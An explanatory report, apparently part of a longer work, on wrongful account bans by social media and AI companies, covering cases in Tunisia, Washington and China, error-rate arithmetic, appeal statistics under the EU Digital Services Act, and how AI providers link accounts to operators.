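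Meshkal's *Facebook Deactivates Accounts of Bloggers, Journalists, Artists* describes these people in the most detail. They included Haythem El Mekki, a prominent radio commentator, and Sarah Ben Hamadi, who said she used her account only with friends and never for politics. All four managers of a Tunis restaurant's Page lost their accounts. Hamdi Toukebri, a DJ, lost both his account and the Page where his artists' collective advertised its concerts to 14,000 followers.

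Some people got their accounts back within a day or two. Rights groups told Facebook in a joint letter, reproduced in Karama's *Facbook Fails to Deliver Answers*, that 20 accounts had reappeared in less than 24 hours without any message to their owners. Benoit Delmas, a French journalist based in Tunisia, recovered his account five to seven minutes after he and his paper contacted Facebook's managers in France for comment. El Mekki's personal account also returned quickly, but his official Page, with about 70,000 followers, was still missing when Meshkal published its article. Toukebri had recovered nothing by then.

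On 4 June, Facebook told Meshkal that it had removed "a small number of profiles" because of a technical error and had since restored them. A representative indicated that the accounts still offline were connected with Facebook's work against coordinated inauthentic behavior. The next day, Facebook announced that it had taken down a network it linked to UReputation, a Tunisian public relations firm. The network included 182 Facebook accounts, 446 Pages, 96 groups and 209 Instagram accounts.

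The case against the firm was substantial. DFRLab (2020), a research unit of the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, had been investigating since September 2019 and published its findings on the same day as Facebook. It found inauthentic Pages aimed at people in ten African countries. Some of the Pages had supported presidential candidates in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire. About 3.8 million accounts followed one or more of the Pages, and Facebook estimated that the network had spent around $331,000 on advertisements. The critics wanted to know who else had lost accounts when Facebook removed the network, but they did not show that Facebook was wrong about the network as a whole.

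Facebook did not publish the names behind the 182 accounts, so outsiders could not compare them with the list of 60. The best evidence on the overlap comes from IWatch, a Tunisian transparency group with a special channel for reporting problems to Facebook. On 8 June its president, Achref Aouadi, said that IWatch had asked Facebook to review 56 accounts. Facebook had restored 28 accounts in all, including 22 of IWatch's 56. After the takedown announcement, IWatch checked its cases again and found that 13 of the people had worked for UReputation. Facebook had not restored any of their accounts. Facebook had also not restored the other 21 accounts, more than a third of IWatch's cases, and IWatch had not connected them with the firm.

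Some of the people who asked for help had therefore worked for the firm, but Facebook admitted that it had removed others' accounts by mistake. Andy Carvin of the Atlantic Council's DFRLab told Meshkal that innocent accounts had come down at exactly the same moment as the network but were not in the data Facebook had shared with his team. He was "almost certain it was an accident". His opinion carries some weight because he had seen the data, but the data came from Facebook, which was also one of the Atlantic Council's largest donors, and he could not share it without the company's permission.

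Facebook did not say what the technical error was. El Mekki believed that the company had counted people as part of UReputation if they were friends with an employee, had run a Page with one, or belonged to the same group as one. He based this partly on his own reasoning and partly on a source he would not name. The restaurant fits his theory, because a rule about shared Pages that caught one of the four managers would catch them all. A faulty program that followed the same links would also catch all four. No public evidence supports either explanation.

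Facebook classed the operation as foreign interference, so its wider rule on associated accounts could cover the 13 people who worked for the firm. It is unknown whether each of them had worked on the deceptive Pages. Facebook may have applied the rule unevenly. Toukebri said he knew of former UReputation workers who had recovered their accounts. This is compatible with Aouadi's figures, which covered only the accounts on IWatch's list.

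Facebook had wrongly grouped some people with the operation, and it restored their accounts as errors within about a week. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had made the same mistake with those still locked out or knew of a real connection. ARTICLE 19 (2020), in *Tunisia*, quotes several musicians and artists who denied any part in the operation. One of them, Deena Abdelwahed, lived in France and was contractually obliged to promote her music on social media.

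Emen Hattab, who helped run a music club, opened a new Instagram account and lost that one too after three days. The reason is unknown, but Facebook's search for returning networks could easily catch an innocent person who opens a new account, since a banned operator would do the same. When a platform wrongly links someone to a network, that person's new account can then look like further evidence against them.

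In December 2020, more than six months after the removals, the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies published the *Open Letter to Facebook, Twitter, and YouTube* from rights groups and activists. They wrote that Tunisian artists and musicians had still not recovered their accounts, and that Facebook had not publicly answered the earlier letter.

### A real protest on a fake Page's listing

When Facebook took down the "Resisters" Page in July 2018, the dispute was over the event listing the Page had created for a protest in Washington, because real activists were using the listing too. Nobody showed that Facebook was wrong about the fake accounts.

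Mark Lance of Shut It Down D.C., one of the groups involved, told WGBH (2018) that activists had been planning the protest since June, at first offline and through people they knew. They were responding to a rally that white supremacists had announced for the city. Resisters sought out the five groups that became the protest's co-hosts. After Facebook deleted the event listing, Shut It Down D.C. acknowledged in tweets reported by DCist (2018) that Resisters had created the event. It added that local organizers had supplied their own messages, graphics and videos and had promoted only their own views.

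Facebook said that the legitimate Pages had "unwittingly helped build interest" in the event (Manila Bulletin, 2018). The activists knew they were promoting a protest, but they had not known who ran one of the co-hosting Pages. An activist in the same article feared that turnout would suffer while people tried to find out which groups were legitimate.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that Facebook had given the co-hosts no chance to show that the protest was real. EFF (2018) said that 18 local groups were involved and that more than 2,000 users had registered. It also cited a precedent from 2010, when Facebook removed the Egyptian page "We Are All Khaled Said" because its administrator used a false name, then let the page continue once another administrator stepped in. That page later called for the protests of 25 January 2011.

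Facebook could probably have done the same in Washington. It had described the five Pages as legitimate, so giving them the event would have ended the fake Page's control and kept the protest's audience together. People who had signed up deserved to know who first invited them, but Facebook could have told them without deleting the event.

Facebook instead offered to help organizers promote a new event. According to HuffPost, several activists thought one of the company's emails looked like spam or phishing. The new event soon had more than 1,500 people attending or interested, so the activists recovered much of their audience. But they had to do it in the days just before the protest.

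Facebook may have grouped the fake accounts correctly in this case, but it wrongly treated everything they had created as part of the deception, including an event that by then also belonged to other people.

### Chinese dissidents in a spam sweep

On 31 May 2019, four days before the 30th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, Twitter suspended many accounts critical of the Chinese government. Their owners included activists, human rights lawyers and journalists (EFF, 2019). Twitter apologized but did not say how many accounts it had suspended. Activists said hundreds (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019), while a human rights worker cited by the *New York Times* put the number of users at more than 100 (Weekly Voice).

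Many users suspected that Beijing had arranged the suspensions. Twitter denied this the next day, stating that Chinese authorities had not mass-reported the accounts (Cuthbertson, 2019, *Twitter 'accidentally' suspends Chinese dissidents' accounts ahead of Tiananmen Square anniversary*). It attributed the suspensions to routine work against spam and inauthentic behavior. "Sometimes our routine actions catch false positives or we make errors", it wrote in a tweet that The Next Web reproduces.

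Twitter misjudged the dissidents' conduct in this case. It took them for spammers or manipulators but never claimed that they worked for anyone, and it did not reveal what its systems had detected. Users in China, where the government blocks Twitter, have to connect through relay servers and often hide their names, as the owners of fake accounts do. This may explain some of the mistakes, but not all of them, because at least two of the best-known people affected lived in the United States.

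Twitter apologized within about a day but took longer to restore the accounts. When EFF wrote about the case, some of the more prominent accounts were back, but many others were still suspended.

### Who gets caught, and who gets noticed

Many of the innocent people in these cases had been close to a real operation for honest reasons. Delaware was reporting a hoax, and the Washington organizers had accepted help from a Page that sought them out. Activists and journalists whom deceptive networks try to contact, and researchers who look for those networks, are especially likely to share hashtags, Pages and contacts with the accounts that a platform wants to remove. These traces are therefore weaker evidence against them than against someone with no honest reason to be near the operation.

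In June 2019, Twitter warned outside researchers not to look for trolls by searching for accounts that resembled the ones it had published. It said many bad actors imitate legitimate users, so such a search often catches real people who share a political view. Companies have private data that should make their searches more accurate, but Twitter had that data when it suspended Delaware and when it assigned the 228 Venezuelan accounts to Russia.

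How quickly a company corrected a mistake depended a good deal on whom the victim could reach. A newspaper could telephone Facebook for Delmas, and he got his account back within minutes. Delaware's support requests got no result until a journalist took up his case. The Tunisian musicians lost their advocate when IWatch learned about UReputation and stopped pressing their case.

For the same reasons, the known cases are a poor sample of all errors. An innocent person who loses an account usually knows it but may have no way to make it public. The Chinese suspensions became news because many well-known critics lost their accounts at once, just before an anniversary that reporters were already covering. A shopkeeper suspended at the same time would probably have gone unnoticed. Twitter was then challenging up to 8 to 10 million accounts a week for possible manipulation. Facebook said in its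 May 2020 report that it does not announce routine removals of spam networks.

Nearly a quarter of the people whose accounts IWatch asked Facebook to review turned out to have worked for the firm behind the operation, which IWatch did not know when it took up their cases. Counting everyone who claims to be innocent will therefore include some people who are not, and counting only restored accounts will miss innocent people whose accounts the platform never restored.

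When a company names the wrong operator, it may receive no complaint. The people who ran the Venezuelan accounts had nothing to gain by telling Twitter that they weren't Russian. Outsiders could examine the 228 accounts only because Twitter had mistakenly attributed them to Russia and published them. Twitter explained in June 2019 that it releases such data only for networks it can reliably tie to a state. If it had instead mistaken a government's network for a commercial spammer's, it would not have published the data, and outsiders could not have checked the attribution.

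## How often are bans wrong, and do appeals put them right?

The known cases are a poor sample, so outsiders depend on totals that companies publish to learn how often bans are wrong. Several of these totals look like error rates but measure something else.

Three rates are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that a system flags. The wrongful share of bans is the share of banned accounts that were innocent. The overturn rate is the share of appealed bans that the platform reverses. A platform can truthfully report that it bans only one innocent account in a thousand even when more than half of the accounts it bans are innocent.

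### When most flagged accounts are innocent

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and bans every account its detector flags. The detector catches 90 percent of fake accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of genuine ones. If 1 percent of the accounts are fake, the platform bans 900,000 fake accounts and 99,000 genuine ones, so 9.9 percent of its bans are wrong. If only 0.1 percent are fake, it bans 90,000 fake accounts and 99,900 genuine ones, so 52.6 percent of its bans are wrong.

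The detector is equally good in both cases. Only the base rate has changed, which is the share of accounts that are fake to begin with. For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false positive rate f, the formula is:

wrongful share = f × (1 − b) ÷ [f × (1 − b) + d × b]

| Share of accounts that are fake | Fake accounts banned | Genuine accounts banned | Wrongful share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
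| 5% | 4,500,000 | 95,000 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 52.6% |
| 0.001% | 900 | 99,999 | 99.1% |

Facebook as a whole is near the top row. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4 percent of Facebook's daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth. The share is probably much higher among new registrations. Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts in the fourth quarter, many times more than 5 percent of its daily users, so most were probably never in regular use.

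Covert political networks belong in the bottom row. The Tunisian firm's network, for example, had 182 Facebook accounts. If one account in 100,000 belongs to such a network, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent users is useless by itself. To bring the wrongful share down to 10 percent, it could wrongly flag only 100 of the nearly 100 million innocent users, or one in a million.

Investigators reduce this problem by starting from a lead. If half of the accounts that share a device with a known fake are also fake, only about 0.1 percent of the detector's bans in that group would be wrongful. In practice the improvement is smaller, because innocent people close to an operation resemble it more than strangers do, so the detector is more likely to flag them. If it flagged 10 percent of these innocent people, the wrongful share of bans would be back at 10 percent.

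Researchers have also relied on public bot detectors that misclassify accounts. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer, a tool that rated how much a Twitter account resembled a bot. For three months, they tracked the scores of 4,134 English and German accounts that they already knew to be human or automated. The scores were less accurate in German and changed over time, so even a cautious threshold misclassified some people as bots and some bots as people.

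Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots, meaning automated accounts built to pass as people and sway opinion. They found no social bots among them. Botometer's developers had advised against treating any one score as the line between bots and people, but many studies did so anyway. These tests are now of historical interest, since Botometer lost live access to Twitter data in 2023. They also don't measure the error rate of a platform's own systems, which can use login records that Botometer never had.

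### One removal in ten

Meta published its first worldwide estimate of its own mistakes in December 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta removed less than 1 percent of them, and less than 0.1 percent by mistake. More than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. Meta summarized this as about one mistaken removal in ten.

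The error rates of one in a thousand and one in ten count the same mistakes against different totals. The first is the share of all content that was wrongly removed, which is close to the false positive rate because nearly all content is innocent. The second is the share of removals that were wrong. Anyone comparing two companies has to check that both use the same measure.

The estimate covers content and does not carry over to accounts. Meta disables some accounts after a series of violations, each of which adds a "strike". Suppose a ban takes five strikes and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being a mistake. In 41 percent of bans, at least one strike would be a mistake, and without it the user would have stayed below the threshold. All five would be mistakes in only one ban in 100,000. The share of bans that are wrong therefore depends on whether one mistaken strike is enough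 to make a ban wrong.

Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent of each other. In December 2025 Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude picture even though the photographer had blurred it as Meta's rules require, and restored it the following March. Someone who prepares every picture the same way could get the same mistaken strike repeatedly. For the worst offences, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, Meta can disable an account after one violation, so a single mistake can lead to a wrongful ban.

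Meta also assesses its own accuracy. It reported that measured nudity rose on both apps that quarter, and attributed much of the rise to new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labeled the samples. An error rate based on reviewers' labels could change for the same reason.

### Anthropic's bans and reversals

AI companies also ban accounts on a large scale. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The table also includes figures for the three earlier half-years, taken from Anthropic's February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 updates.

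| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
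| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the latest half-year, the company reversed 0.37 percent of all bans, or 10.6 percent of those appealed. Neither figure is the share of bans that were wrong, because the owners of about 96 percent of the banned accounts never appealed, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those accounts were wrongly banned.

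The published totals are consistent with very different rates of wrongful bans. If every innocent user appealed and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, 42,000 of the banned accounts were innocent, or 0.37 percent. If only 5 percent of innocent users appealed, because the rest gave up or opened another account, and reviewers recognized half of those who did, then 1.68 million of the banned accounts were innocent, or 14.7 percent, since 5 percent of 1.68 million is 84,000 and half of that is 42,000.

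The share of bans that were wrong could be below 0.37 percent, because reviewers may restore some guilty accounts and some appeals concern bans from an earlier half-year. An evader who opens a thousand accounts adds a thousand bans and perhaps no appeals, which lowers the figure without any change in how Anthropic treats ordinary customers. A mistaken ban on a company may stop a whole team's work but add only one account to the total.

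The rise in the overturn rate from 3.3 to 10.6 percent is hard to interpret. Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold from one half-year to the next, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more innocent people, become more willing to admit mistakes, or banned more accounts for reasons users can easily disprove.

The last possibility has some support. Anthropic's two 2025 updates mention only violations of its usage policy, while the 2026 updates add its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on which countries it serves. A user can probably disprove a false claim about their country more easily than a false accusation of misuse. But the January 2026 update already listed the added grounds, and the overturn rate was still low then.

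Other figures from AI companies are less informative. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI does file data on its European services, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, it records warnings as suspensions and sometimes counts several actions against one item. A reversal rate based on those "suspensions" would mix people who lost their accounts with people who received a warning.

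Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai subject to that law. Its overview describes Claude models specially instructed or trained to monitor for violations, but does not give their error rates.

### What a random audit would add

A company could estimate the share of bans that are wrongful by reinvestigating a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. If an audit of 1,000 bans found 30 mistakes, the estimate would be 3 percent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Across 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 220,000 to 460,000 innocent accounts. This range is wide, but much narrower than the one that appeals allow.

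Facebook did something similar when its staff checked random samples of the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught. Such a check adds little if the auditors see only the evidence that produced the ban. They need new evidence, such as proof of identity or a conversation with the user, and gathering it is slow.

The audit should also sample different kinds of bans separately. If it pools millions of bans on new scripted accounts with a few thousand on people who had used their accounts for years, an average error rate of 1 percent could hide a rate of 30 percent in the smaller group.

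Meta said in its third-quarter report that it regularly audits accounts banned under its policy on dangerous organizations, and it promised further reviews to make sure that bans were still valid under its current rules. It did not publish how many of the audited bans had been wrong.

### Complaints under European law

Appeals matter most to the person who has lost an account, even if they are a poor way to measure errors. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets minimum standards for them. Platforms must give users a specific reason for restricting their content and cite the law or rule involved, and their public reports must cover the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Users can complain to the platform for free and take the dispute to a certified outside body. Article 20 of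 the DSA also forbids platforms to decide complaints by automation alone.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. Since early 2026, platforms have had to file their figures in a common format, which makes the figures easier to compare, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

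*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an independent tally of those filings, found that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. These totals combine posts, product listings, advertisements and accounts, so they do not measure how often banned users win their appeals.

Reversal rates depend on who complains and why, so the tally is too generous in describing them as the nearest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6 percent of complaints, TikTok in 46.2 percent and the clothing marketplace Shein in 93.5 percent. Shein probably did not make almost ten times as many mistakes per decision as YouTube. Some of its sellers may have supplied missing documents after a removal, which would justify restoring the product even if the removal had been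 correct. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, and such complaints lower the reversal rate however accurate the original decisions were. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without disclosing how any of them ended.

Users went on to take only 14,989 disputes to an outside body in that half-year, and 85.5 percent of those decided went against the platform. Some of those decisions may have been default rulings rather than findings that the platform was wrong. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other services, rules for the user by default when a platform does not send the disputed material within 30 days.

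Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre made about 10,300 decisions, and 88 percent went against the platform. But 7,378 of them were default decisions, made without judging the merits. In the cases it reviewed, the Centre disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Most of those cases concerned reported material that the platform had left up. In cases about removed posts, the Centre disagreed 52 percent of the time.

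Banned users fare worst in appeals to the Centre. It has received more than 14,000 requests to review suspended accounts since June 2025, and more than 5,000 fell within its remit. By the end of March 2026 it had been able to judge fewer than 150 on their merits. It overturned 35 percent of those suspensions, a lower rate than for removed posts, but with so few cases, the platforms' choice of which ones to document could easily have affected the rate. Meta supplied the material needed to judge the case in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they could not find the material, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile.

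A default decision gives the user little, because the Centre's rulings don't bind platforms and it rarely learns whether they have complied. In account cases, the Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. That can be enough to decide whether a joke was hate speech, but not whether a user belongs to a covert network, because that judgment rests on shared devices, money and timing. A musician wrongly linked to such a network could submit a harmless last post without answering the accusation.

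Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary view that Meta's internal complaints process had not given users a lawful way to challenge the company's decisions.

### The Oversight Board's first account ban

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on individual posts, had no power over banned accounts until Meta referred one to it as a pilot. The Board's decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, upheld the permanent ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

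The case was easy to decide, but the Board criticized how Meta had handled it. Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist had complained twice through employees she knew. After the first complaint, it removed a sexual insult but missed the bullseyes. Meta had restricted the account ten times before the ban, but only by blocking live broadcasts, a feature that many people never use. Instagram had no temporary suspension between those restrictions and a permanent ban. Meta's public pages also gave conflicting thresholds for a 30-day restriction on posting, either five strikes or ten.

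More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many said Meta had never told them why it disabled their accounts, or had rejected their appeals within moments. Some said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said they had opened a new account to get help, and Meta had disabled that one as an attempt to evade the ban. These commenters chose to write, so their number doesn't show how common the problem is, but their complaints resemble those of the Tunisian users in 2020.

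Under the Board's principles for the whole industry, platforms should tell users which rule they broke and whether automation played a part, let them explain in writing why the ban is wrong, and keep the reasons and appeal tools available after the ban. The Board wrote that an appeal is ineffective if the same inputs go through the same automated process. Suppose a system has wrongly banned 1,000 people. Rerunning it would leave all of them banned, while an independent reviewer who misses one mistake in ten would leave 100 banned.

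The Board also wants platforms to publish how many bans they issue under each rule and how many followed a government request. Its list does not include error rates or the results of appeals. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues call for both in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, a submission from members of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety.

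The decision has little direct force. It contains no formal recommendations, the Board heard nothing from the banned user, and Meta chose the case. The ruling covered only the user's main account and five of its posts, although Meta had also disabled other accounts linked to the same person, two of which had targeted the journalist. Board member Michael McConnell acknowledged that the Board still has no mandate to accept users' appeals over accounts (McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*).

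### When AI decides both the ban and the appeal

Seven weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that Meta was using AI both to ban people and to reject their appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its fraud rules. They appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal with the message "You cannot request another review of this decision."

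Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until the newspaper intervened. A hacked account can break the rules without its owner doing anything wrong, and an appeal that examines only the posts will miss this.

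These reports conflict with Meta's own description. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) said that people would keep "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement". Notebookcheck contrasted that promise with users' experience of unexplained rejections and no further review. A quick, formulaic rejection doesn't prove that no person was involved, because a hurried employee could send one too. Meta could largely settle the matter by publishing how many account appeals people decide and how long each decision takes.

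Meta is automating other reviews. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that they would handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. The volume of content makes some automation unavoidable. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review.

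Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. If the figures are right, having the new AI make the first decision instead of people would protect more innocent users, and a campaign to bring back human moderators would lead to more mistakes.

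However, the 13 percent is a relative reduction, and Meta did not give the original error rate. If human reviewers are wrong in 10 percent of cases, the new tools are wrong in 8.7 percent. If cheaper reviews let Meta decide twice as many cases, the number of mistakes would rise by 74 percent despite the lower error rate. Meta's reply is also about the tools' overall accuracy, but an appeal needs a reviewer who catches the first reviewer's mistakes. An excellent model reviewing its own decisions may be worse at this than a mediocre person with different information.

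Even a successful appeal may not bring an account back. *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*, an article in LatAm Journalism Review, reports a preliminary count of 154 complaints since 2025 from journalists and news outlets about suspended or blocked accounts. The count comes from CTRL+Z, a nonprofit that campaigns against harm by technology companies. Some cases remained unresolved after a court had intervened, and Meta sometimes never restored accounts, citing technical difficulties.

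### One fault, 8,400 bans

In July 2026 the chat service Discord admitted that a software fault had banned about 8,200 accounts since May and another 200 over a single weekend. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that one user traced the bans to harmless pictures of square grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Discord explained that its systems compare uploads with known harmful material, which can produce false positives. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) also reports the larger figure.

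When Discord's system found a match, it was supposed to pause the user's uploads until an employee had looked at the picture. The fault caused the system to ban the user instead. The fault also stopped the ban from ending automatically, so users stayed banned even after staff had "reviewed and cleared those accounts", in the company's words quoted by GMX.

The fault affected fewer than one in 20,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. That is a very low error rate across all users, even though every one of these bans was wrongful. Discord said it had restored everyone, but users disputed this in a note attached to its post on X.

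Such mistakes come in batches because the same software reviews every account. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a shorter episode in late 2025, when a bug more than doubled the company's false positives for a very brief period. Its rate of mistakes otherwise held steady, and a quarterly average can hide a spike that short.

When wrongful bans come in batches, one correction can clear thousands of people. A reviewer who handles appeals one at a time may treat a banned chess player as an isolated case. If Discord had compared its appeals, it could have noticed that many involved pictures of grids. Once a platform finds the common cause, it should restore every affected account, including those whose owners never appealed.

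### Reasons for users and clues for evaders

Users can answer an accusation only if they know what it is. Twitter may have linked Robert Delaware to Russian trolls because of a hashtag. If it had told him so in 2017, he could have sent Twitter his warnings about the hoax. But a real troll operator could use the same explanation to avoid the hashtag next time.

The risk depends on what the platform reveals. Publishing how many strikes lead to a ban does little harm, because a user has to break the rules to collect them, although some people will stop just short of the limit. Publishing how similar two accounts must be before a system links them is more dangerous, because an operator can adjust a thousand accounts to stay below the threshold. The Oversight Board called for public thresholds for penalties, which platforms can publish without revealing how they detect networks.

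Skeadas and colleagues want a person to review every permanent ban on an established account run by a human, but accept bulk penalties for accounts created by script, since one person can open hundreds a second and each human review is expensive. Fakes are probably much more common among new registrations than among old accounts, which supports treating the two differently. The DSA similarly does not require statements of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. Platforms still need some remedy for newcomers banned by mistake, because innocent people open new accounts too. Evaders can also buy old accounts, so an account's age does not prove that it is genuine.

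For a suspected network, a platform could tell the user which accounts or Pages it believes they helped to run and what kind of evidence links them, such as shared devices or payments, without naming the device or the score. A guilty operator would learn little from this, because they already know which accounts are theirs and can see which ones have disappeared. An innocent user could explain the link, for example by saying that all four managers of a Page work at the same restaurant. If even that much detail would expose a detection method, the platform could show the full evidence in confidence to an outside reviewer. Appeals Centre Europe could review these cases only if platforms sent it the evidence behind the link as well as the user's last post.

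## How do AI companies trace many accounts to one operator?

A company that serves an AI model keeps login and payment records, as a social media platform does, but it also receives everything its customers send to the model, including prompts, uploaded documents and the standing instructions that developers attach to each request. When the model works as an agent, the company can also see its tool calls, which are requests to do something such as run a program or open a web page. Requests that software sends to the model also carry an access key.

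An AI company's records can reveal links between accounts that a social media platform would miss. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. The user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. OpenAI could link the accounts through the prompt, whereas X had only the posts and its own records to compare.

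Users also reveal who they are. Some members of a romance scam in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert campaigns against dissidents. This material is useful, but people exaggerate in reports to their managers, and OpenAI could not verify what the scammers wrote about their victims and income.

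An AI provider can't see what happens to output after it leaves the service. OpenAI could not determine how the Rybar user's texts had reached the X accounts, which also seem to have posted material from elsewhere. One operator might run all six accounts, or six owners might get their posts from the same supplier. In another case, accounts that probably originated in China drafted emails to American officials and analysts in the name of a consulting firm, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

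Even the prompts may look harmless. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a studio in China that used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI put much of the activity it investigates in a "gray zone", where the same request for a translation or a website could be innocent or abusive depending on context.

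AI companies cannot go back and read some customers' prompts because, under an arrangement called zero data retention, they do not keep what those customers send or receive. Anthropic found that a platform for researchers in countries Anthropic does not serve had used such an arrangement to hide its content.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly copying abilities from Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objected to rivals distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 16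 million messages and answers with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

The totals average about 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer working with an AI agent could reach within days, so Anthropic had to compare accounts with each other. It gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is unremarkable on its own. But Anthropic saw variations on prompts like it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

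Anthropic published different amounts of evidence for its two conclusions, that the accounts belonged together and that a particular company was behind them.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that the accounts belonged together | Evidence for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
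| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Little published; Anthropic wrote that the mixture of account types had made coordination harder to detect | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Little published; nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

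Anthropic stated "high confidence" in all three attributions. It based them on infrastructure, matching IP addresses, and request metadata, which is information that accompanies a prompt, such as when it was sent and by what software. In some cases it also relied on partners that had seen the same actors on their own services.

Anthropic thought that the synchronized accounts in the DeepSeek case were dividing the work to increase speed and avoid detection. A reseller, a business that passes many customers' requests to a provider through its own accounts, would divide work the same way for any customer. The timing and payments therefore suggest common management but can't show that DeepSeek was the customer. That conclusion depends on separate evidence, metadata whose contents Anthropic did not publish. If the metadata identified particular researchers, it is strong evidence that they were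 involved, but it doesn't show whether their employer ordered the work.

The campaign's rapid move to a new Claude model is weak evidence that MiniMax was behind it, since many ordinary customers also try a new model on the day it comes out. The match with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the launch could have turned out not to fit the attribution.

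### What outsiders could check

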